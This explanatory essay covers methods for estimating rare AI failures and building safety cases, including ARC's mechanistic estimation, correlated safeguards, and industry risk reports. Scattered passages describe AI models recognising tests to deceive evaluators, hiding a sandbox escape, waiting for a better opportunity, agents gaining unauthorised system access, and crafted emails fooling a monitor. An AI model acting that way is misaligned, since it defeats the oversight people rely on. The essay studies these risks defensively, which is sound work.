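Sampling already estimates averages well, so heuristic arguments would be most useful for failures that are too rare to appear in a test. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared methods for estimating how often a small language model outputs a particular token that it rarely produces. They tested the methods on transformers with one to four layers, using inputs from eight precisely defined sources.

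Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that make the rare token more likely, draw those inputs more often than the original source would, and give each one a smaller weight to compensate. If a method makes a triggering input 1,000 times as common, each occurrence gets a weight of one thousandth.

The other two extrapolate from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. One fits a Gaussian to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score. The other splits the final activations into two parts and assumes they are independent, so that it can combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other. 10,000 inputs then give 100 million combinations, some of which may produce a token that none of the original inputs did.

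In one set of results, a baseline that gave every token the same estimate had an average error score of 6.5, where lower is better. The Gaussian fit scored 5.8, the recombined activations 3.8, and the two searches 3.3 and 2.2. Hilton reported in a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, that the methods using the model's internals still beat plain sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies a weakness in each approach. For the rarest tokens, the searches often find no triggering input and return an estimate of zero, which could hide a real failure. The recombination method removes correlations between the parts, but the parts can still depend on each other. For example, if *x* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then *x* and *x*² are uncorrelated, although *x* determines *x*². In language models, the remaining dependence mostly leads to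 overestimates.

The 2026 paper also describes breaking a rare event into stages. A probability of one in a billion is the product of nine conditional probabilities of one in ten, each large enough to estimate from a modest sample.

### The matching sampling principle

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their 2022 paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems under control. Since 2025, ARC has judged its methods by the matching sampling principle, which it sets out in *Competing with sampling*. This principle is a conjecture that every type of network has an estimator at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, provided the estimator receives a short explanation of the network's structure.

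The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term that ARC has not fully defined. Roughly, it means that the estimator can't treat the inputs it has examined as representative of the rest. Suppose a simple heuristic argument predicts an average output of 0, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator returns only 100/2ⁿ, because the 100 results don't change its prediction of 0 for the other inputs.

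ARC defends this seemingly perverse rule by arguing that if the network outputs 1 everywhere, something in its weights must cause this, and an explanation of its behaviour should include that cause. The rule is meant for networks that behave differently in tests.

ARC also gives an example of how using structure could reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

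### Wide random networks

ARC's first results under this standard were for artificial problems, such as estimating the chance that a random direction satisfies a list of random linear conditions. ARC then studied untrained networks, whose weights are still random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses cumulant propagation to estimate the average output of such a network on Gaussian inputs without running the network.

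The calculation starts from the known cumulants of the inputs. The program can calculate exactly how multiplying by a weight matrix changes these cumulants. It replaces each ReLU with a series of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables and keeps only the first few terms. It tracks cumulants up to a chosen order *K* through every layer to the output.

This is accurate for wide layers because the omitted terms are small. In a layer of *n* units, the covariance between two different units is typically around 1/√*n*, or 1/16 for 256 units, and the omitted terms contain higher powers of this number. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the layer gets wider, so Wu and colleagues treat repeated units separately. When they left out this adjustment and a related one, making the network wider no longer reduced the error. With both adjustments, the squared error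 falls in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ.

They proved that their best version needs about *n* times less computation than sampling for the same accuracy, if the network is wide enough for its depth and the target error is small. The proof covers units that apply a polynomial, but the experiments used ReLUs. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

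The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. In one experiment, the output was 1 if a final sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. Cumulant propagation estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. That many samples would almost certainly include no such event, so sampling could not give a useful estimate.

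These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that its programs often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised them for the hardware.

### A public contest on deeper networks

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) started a contest to improve these methods, with prizes of at least $100,000. The contest allows any method, but ARC strongly predicts in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best possible algorithms will avoid sampling. The first main phase used random networks with 32 layers of 256 units each.

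The published entries do not support that prediction at this depth. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's summary, reports that ARC's third-order method had a 46-fold advantage over sampling on networks with 4 layers but only 1.3-fold on those with 32, where it was also unstable. Tracking fourth-order cumulants at 32 layers used up 122 gigabytes of memory. The best published methods ran the network on carefully chosen inputs.

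Some entrants combined the two approaches. Suppose a unit in the sixth layer tends to rise and fall with the output. If cumulant propagation supplies the unit's true average, the program can calculate how far its sample average is from the true one and correct its estimate of the output. One team reduced the variance by a factor of 2.39 this way. If the supplied average is wrong, however, the correction adds an error that more samples won't remove.

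The census covers only part of the field, because the creators of the leading entries published nothing. Those entries had squared errors about a hundred times smaller than the best published ones. The second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, uses networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. These networks should suit cumulant propagation better. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which is one-eighth of what it was in the first phase.

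### Overlooked dependence

A heuristic estimate can be badly wrong without any warning. In ARC's example of three conditions, if one unusual kind of prompt triggers all three together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million. That is a trillion times the estimate, even though the probability of each condition is correct. Sampling can expose a mistake about common behaviour, but the most important estimates concern events too rare to check this way.

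*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, acknowledges that a heuristic estimator could perform terribly if its assumptions are false. It argues that whenever this happens, there is a better heuristic argument that would explain the failure and correct the estimate. This belief follows what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, that a striking pattern in mathematics has a reason. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes testing a formal version of the principle on random networks.

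The principle is plausible, and the history of number theory supports it. But it implies only that a correction exists. Someone deciding whether to deploy a network needs to know whether the current estimate is missing a correction, and no method can yet assign a confidence level to the answer.

### From random networks to trained ones

Training adjusts the weights so that units work together, which creates the kind of dependence that cumulant propagation leaves out. ARC says its current method would need adapting for trained networks, because particular high-order cumulants can become important in them. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent.

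The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction. The random starting network is the base case, and the inductive step, which is still missing, is a procedure that updates the explanation each time gradient descent changes the weights. ARC has made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights, of which only the second is trained. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires identifying and using structure, and calls continued failure "a huge red flag". ARC's *AlgZoo* presents trained models with fewer than 1,500 weights that still have no full explanation.

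As with undetectable backdoors, inspecting the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. ARC therefore plans to observe the whole training run.

The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and nobody has one for the questions that people ask a chatbot. ARC proposes learning one from samples of real questions. It considers this safe because nothing has shaped the questions to look good to testers, as training may have done to the network. The method also needs a definition of a catastrophic output. ARC's simplest proposal is to build a detector out of other AI models, though it acknowledges that a cleverer model might fool them.

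### What would count as success

ARC usually tests a mechanistic estimate by comparing its squared error with that of sampling, given the same amount of computation. Outsiders can therefore check ARC's claims wherever they can measure the true value.

*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by ARC's new executive director, describes the organisation's most ambitious goals. ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, and extend this to models trained on real-world data. The resulting estimates would also have to show what sampling cannot, such as how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

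ARC's director thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds to the programme's second assumption, that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

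## Combining the evidence into an assurance case

Someone who has to decide now whether to use a network can't wait for a theory of its weights. They may have good test scores, a proof of one narrow property and a few safeguards around the network, but none of these is enough on its own. Safety engineers combine such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. A safety case is an assurance case for a claim about safety. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, note that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and suggest that they could also help to govern advanced AI.

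### A warehouse cart and an office assistant

In an imaginary warehouse, 20 driverless carts share the aisles with people. Each cart has a camera and a vision network that detects people and slows the cart. As a fallback, a laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a few lines of ordinary code cut the motor if anything comes within two metres. In an imaginary office, an assistant built on a general language model reads the staff's email, edits their files and runs programs for them.

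The assurance case for the carts starts with the claim that they will hit a person less than once in ten years. The evidence is test results for the network and the scanner. The argument linking this evidence to the claim is that a collision can happen only if both miss the same person. One assumption is that a cart can stop within two metres, which depends on its load and the state of the floor. The case should also list the known doubts and what the engineers did about each.

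A doubt can concern the claim, the evidence or the link between them. The claim is in doubt if a cart may already have hit someone, and the evidence is in doubt if the test log may have recorded a miss as a success. The link is in doubt if the tests were accurate but all took place in daylight, and the warehouse also runs at night. This last problem is easy to overlook because every statement in the evidence is still true.

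### From tolerable harm to a number of trials

Suppose people cross in front of a cart 1,000 times a day, 300 days a year. That makes 3 million crossings in ten years, during which the network and the scanner may both miss the same person at most once. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate on the complete system would take 9 million trials without a joint miss.

Testing the two parts separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together. If the network detects the person in all of 30,000 independent crossings, its miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The scanner is then allowed to miss up to 1 in 300 of the people the network misses, and 900 trials with such people without a miss support that limit. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

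But those 900 trials must involve people whom the network misses. Ordinary crossings would show only that the scanner usually works, and it might still fail in the cases where the network does. The engineers have to find out which scenes cause the network to miss people, perhaps someone crouching behind a pallet in poor light, and stage them for the scanner. They should also add to the list of assumptions that the staged scenes resemble the misses that will occur in the aisles.

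The company would find it hard even to say how much harm from the assistant is tolerable. The assistant could leak a contract, delete a folder or send an offensive message in someone's name, and these harms have no common unit. The company could set separate limits, such as no unapproved payments and at most one serious leak in five years. But it can't count the opportunities for a leak beforehand, because staff will find new uses for the assistant once they have it.

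### Safeguards that miss the same failures

Multiplying two safeguards' overall miss rates gives the share of failures that both miss only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose safeguards A and B each miss 1% of failures. If they are independent, 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of failures get past both. If half of the failures that get past A also get past B, the share is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%, which is 50 times as many.

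| Out of 100,000 failures | Independent safeguards | Half of A's misses also defeat B |
|---|---|---|
| A misses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B misses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both miss | 10 | 500 |

Testing each safeguard alone would give the same results in both columns. Running both on the same 1,000 failures would probably reveal the difference, because the expected number of joint misses is 5 in the dependent case and 0.1 in the independent case. When each safeguard misses 1% of failures, even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the joint miss rate. Adding more safeguards doesn't help against a cause that defeats them all. If 0.5% of failures have such a cause, ten safeguards will still miss at least 0.5%.

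The camera and the scanner work on different physical principles, so there is good reason to expect that they will rarely miss the same things. But steam or dust could blind both, and so could a power cut. The engineers can deal with the power cut by making the motor stop whenever the scanner sends no signal.

The assistant might have three safeguards: training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, a second model that monitors its actions, and a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what its programs can reach. If the monitor and the assistant had similar training, a cleverly worded email may fool both. An attacker can search for such wording, so the two may fail together much more often under attack than in the ordinary failures engineers measure. The sandbox doesn't interpret text, so it is a more independent safeguard, provided someone has set it up correctly.

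Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AI agents under test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in 2026, in some cases because a test environment was misconfigured. A safety case should therefore treat a closed sandbox as an assumption that somebody has to check. Somebody also has to check that safeguards are switched on, because even a filter that does well in tests catches nothing when it isn't running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors for eleven months.

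### Evidence for the five claims

The table shows what evidence each system could have for the five claims about a trained network.

| Claim | Warehouse carts | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Backpropagation computes the gradient correctly | Proof, plus checks of the code | The same |
| 2. Training reaches a low loss | Measurement after training | The same |
| 3. Accuracy holds on new data from the same source | Test on new recordings from this warehouse | Test on a sample of office tasks, which goes out of date as requests change |
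| 4. Serious failures are rarer than a stated rate | Trials of the network, and of the scanner on scenes that defeat the network | Attempts to provoke failures, and forecasts from them, but no firm limit if users adapt or the model recognises tests |
| 5. A stated property holds for every input in a set | The code cuts the motor whenever the scanner reports an object within two metres | The code blocks any payment that a person hasn't approved |

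Claims 1 and 2 matter little to either decision, because the networks are already trained. For both systems, the most useful proof for claim 5 covers only the ordinary code around the network. That code deals with the main hazard in the warehouse but removes only some of the hazards in the office, where the assistant could still leak a contract in an email that the code permits. Output checkers can help with some of the assistant's work, such as accounts that must balance, but not most of it.

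If the tests go well, the evidence can support the original claim about the carts. The company would do better to limit the assistant to uses the evidence can support. It could let the assistant draft messages for a person to send, run programs only in a sandbox and edit only files that have a backup. These limits make the assistant less useful, and staff who approve hundreds of drafts a day may stop reading them carefully. The assurance case should therefore include a test of whether staff notice errors planted in the drafts.

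### Looking for evidence against the case

In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger, partly because they assumed the aircraft was safe after the type had flown for over 30 years.

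An author who expects the system to be safe will tend to collect supporting evidence, so someone else should have the job of trying to refute the case. In the warehouse, that person might notice that the scanner sweeps a single plane at ankle height and could miss someone leaning into the aisle from a shelf. The 900 trials would not have revealed this if everyone in them was standing on the floor.

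Monitoring continues the search after the carts enter service. Each time the scanner stops a cart for a person, staff can check the recording to see whether the network had missed that person. At the network's limit of 1 miss in 10,000, they should find about 30 such misses a year. If they found five within six working days, the engineers should conclude that something has changed, because the chance of that at the stated rate is below 1 in 2,000. The engineers should specify the response in the case beforehand, for example that all the carts slow to walking pace until somebody finds the cause.

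Monitoring the assistant is harder because many failures leave no obvious trace. A blocked payment appears in a log, but people may not notice a confidential figure in a permitted email. Withdrawing the assistant is also harder if the office depends on it, so the company needs to keep another way of doing the work.

### What aviation and road-vehicle standards accept

Aviation regulators do not require proof that a learned component gives the right answer on every input. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine learning guidance, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not systems that make decisions without human oversight.

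Aviation engineers normally trace each part of a program back to a requirement, but nobody can do this for a single weight in a neural network. EASA therefore proposes "learning assurance", in which the developer defines the conditions the network will operate in and shows that the data represent them. The developer then tests the network on separate data and gives a numerical limit on how much worse it could perform on new inputs. The guidance applies only to networks that stop learning before they enter service. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on how to turn this approach into detailed specifications.

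The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate road-vehicle standards for two sources of danger. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, and ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a detector that fails to recognise a cyclist at dusk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both ideas to AI components and calls for an assurance argument that covers the data, the tests and monitoring on the road. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

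ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a strict safety requirement between two redundant parts and develop each to a less demanding level, but only if they show that the parts are sufficiently independent.

This approach would suit the carts, because their engineers can describe the aisles, the lighting and the speeds. But the assistant's operating conditions would have to include any text someone might send to the office, and nobody could show that a dataset represents all of that.

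### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable models have started to write documents that resemble safety cases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommended structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation will be hard. The guidelines do not cover how the finished model is used, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

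Several of the guidelines correspond to the steps above. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account by 卜, describes a dissent report, in which a different team member looks for flaws in the case and the training team has to respond. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. A run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. A new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause all affected runs. These rules are valuable because they settle who can stop a run before anyone is under pressure to continue it.

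By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it can't yet rely on alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models attack the sandbox. This is a serious search for defeating evidence, although a misaligned model could find an escape route and not report it.

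Independent critics doubt that such measures amount to a safety case. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi praises OpenAI's list but thinks that following all of it would still not be enough for a sufficiently advanced system, and worries about relying on a list of risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the dangers of advanced AI, similarly argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that any list of worrying scenarios will leave out outcomes nobody could have expected. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for frontier AI for neglecting lessons from established safety engineering.

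MIRI's objection applies in principle to the carts, since their engineers might also overlook a hazard. But a slow cart can do harm in only a few ways, so a careful list of hazards can be nearly complete. The objection is much stronger for a model that can write and run its own programs.

OpenAI later proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text and is essentially the loss in claim 2. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become more dangerous without crossing the limit. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations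 alongside perplexity.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* on its models divides the argument about misalignment into eight main claims and lists the argument's limitations. The report also covers automated research and chemical and biological weapons, but *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that its arguments there are less formal.

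One of the eight claims is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how the models were trained, and tests of their alignment. Anthropic rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each line alone.

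It is reasonable to conclude "very unlikely" from these ratings if the four lines of evidence would fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a one in five chance of failing to detect a misaligned model. If the failures were independent, the chance that all four would fail is one in 625. If a model that recognises tests could deceive all four, the chance might be close to one in five. This concern is realistic because Anthropic itself lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

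Anthropic also raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A developer that revises its conclusion when evidence goes against it is using the document as intended, but a reader can't tell from a word such as "low" how much risk remains.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. It has often accepted Anthropic's conclusion more readily than the argument for it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but considered several supporting claims weak. METR based its agreement partly on the fact that people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is weak evidence against rare failures, or against the possibility that a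 model is waiting for a better opportunity.

METR was more critical of the February report's argument about AI systems automating research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's review of the August edition, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

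The value of a review depends on the reviewer's access and freedom to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The team has six members and can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. With that access, reviewers can check for themselves whether a filter was running.

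### The comparison with medicines

Regulators approve medicines that work in trials even when nobody knows how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for over 70 years before John Vane discovered its main mechanism in 1971. People sometimes argue that neural networks should be judged the same way.

The comparison with medicine holds for controlled evidence. A trial assigns patients at random to the medicine or an alternative, so a large difference in outcomes is probably due to the medicine. The office could likewise test the assistant without a theory of its weights, by assigning tasks at random to staff with and without it and comparing the errors.

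A network should be monitored after it is approved, as a drug is, because approval is only one stage in collecting the evidence. If none of 3,000 trial patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) reached the American market in 1999, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial showed an increased risk of heart attacks and strokes.

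But some users look for ways to misuse a model, and nothing in a patient's body deliberately tries to make a medicine harmful. The closest medical parallel is antibiotic resistance, which may mean that an old trial no longer shows what a drug can do. Resistance usually takes time to spread, but a message that defeats one copy of a model may defeat every copy the same day.

A medicine also stays the same after its trial, and its manufacturer needs permission to change the formula. A developer may replace the model behind an assistant within weeks, or give it new tools, and the earlier trial will then have tested a different system. The people and tasks change as well. Human biology hardly changes in a decade, but staff who trust the assistant with summaries this month may trust it with contracts next month.

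The carts are much closer to a medicine, because their network weights are fixed, the aisles change slowly and few people try to cause a collision. The warehouse can rely on its trials until it changes the carts, the layout or the lighting. The office should repeat its trial whenever the developer changes the model or its tools, and at regular intervals even if nothing seems to have changed.
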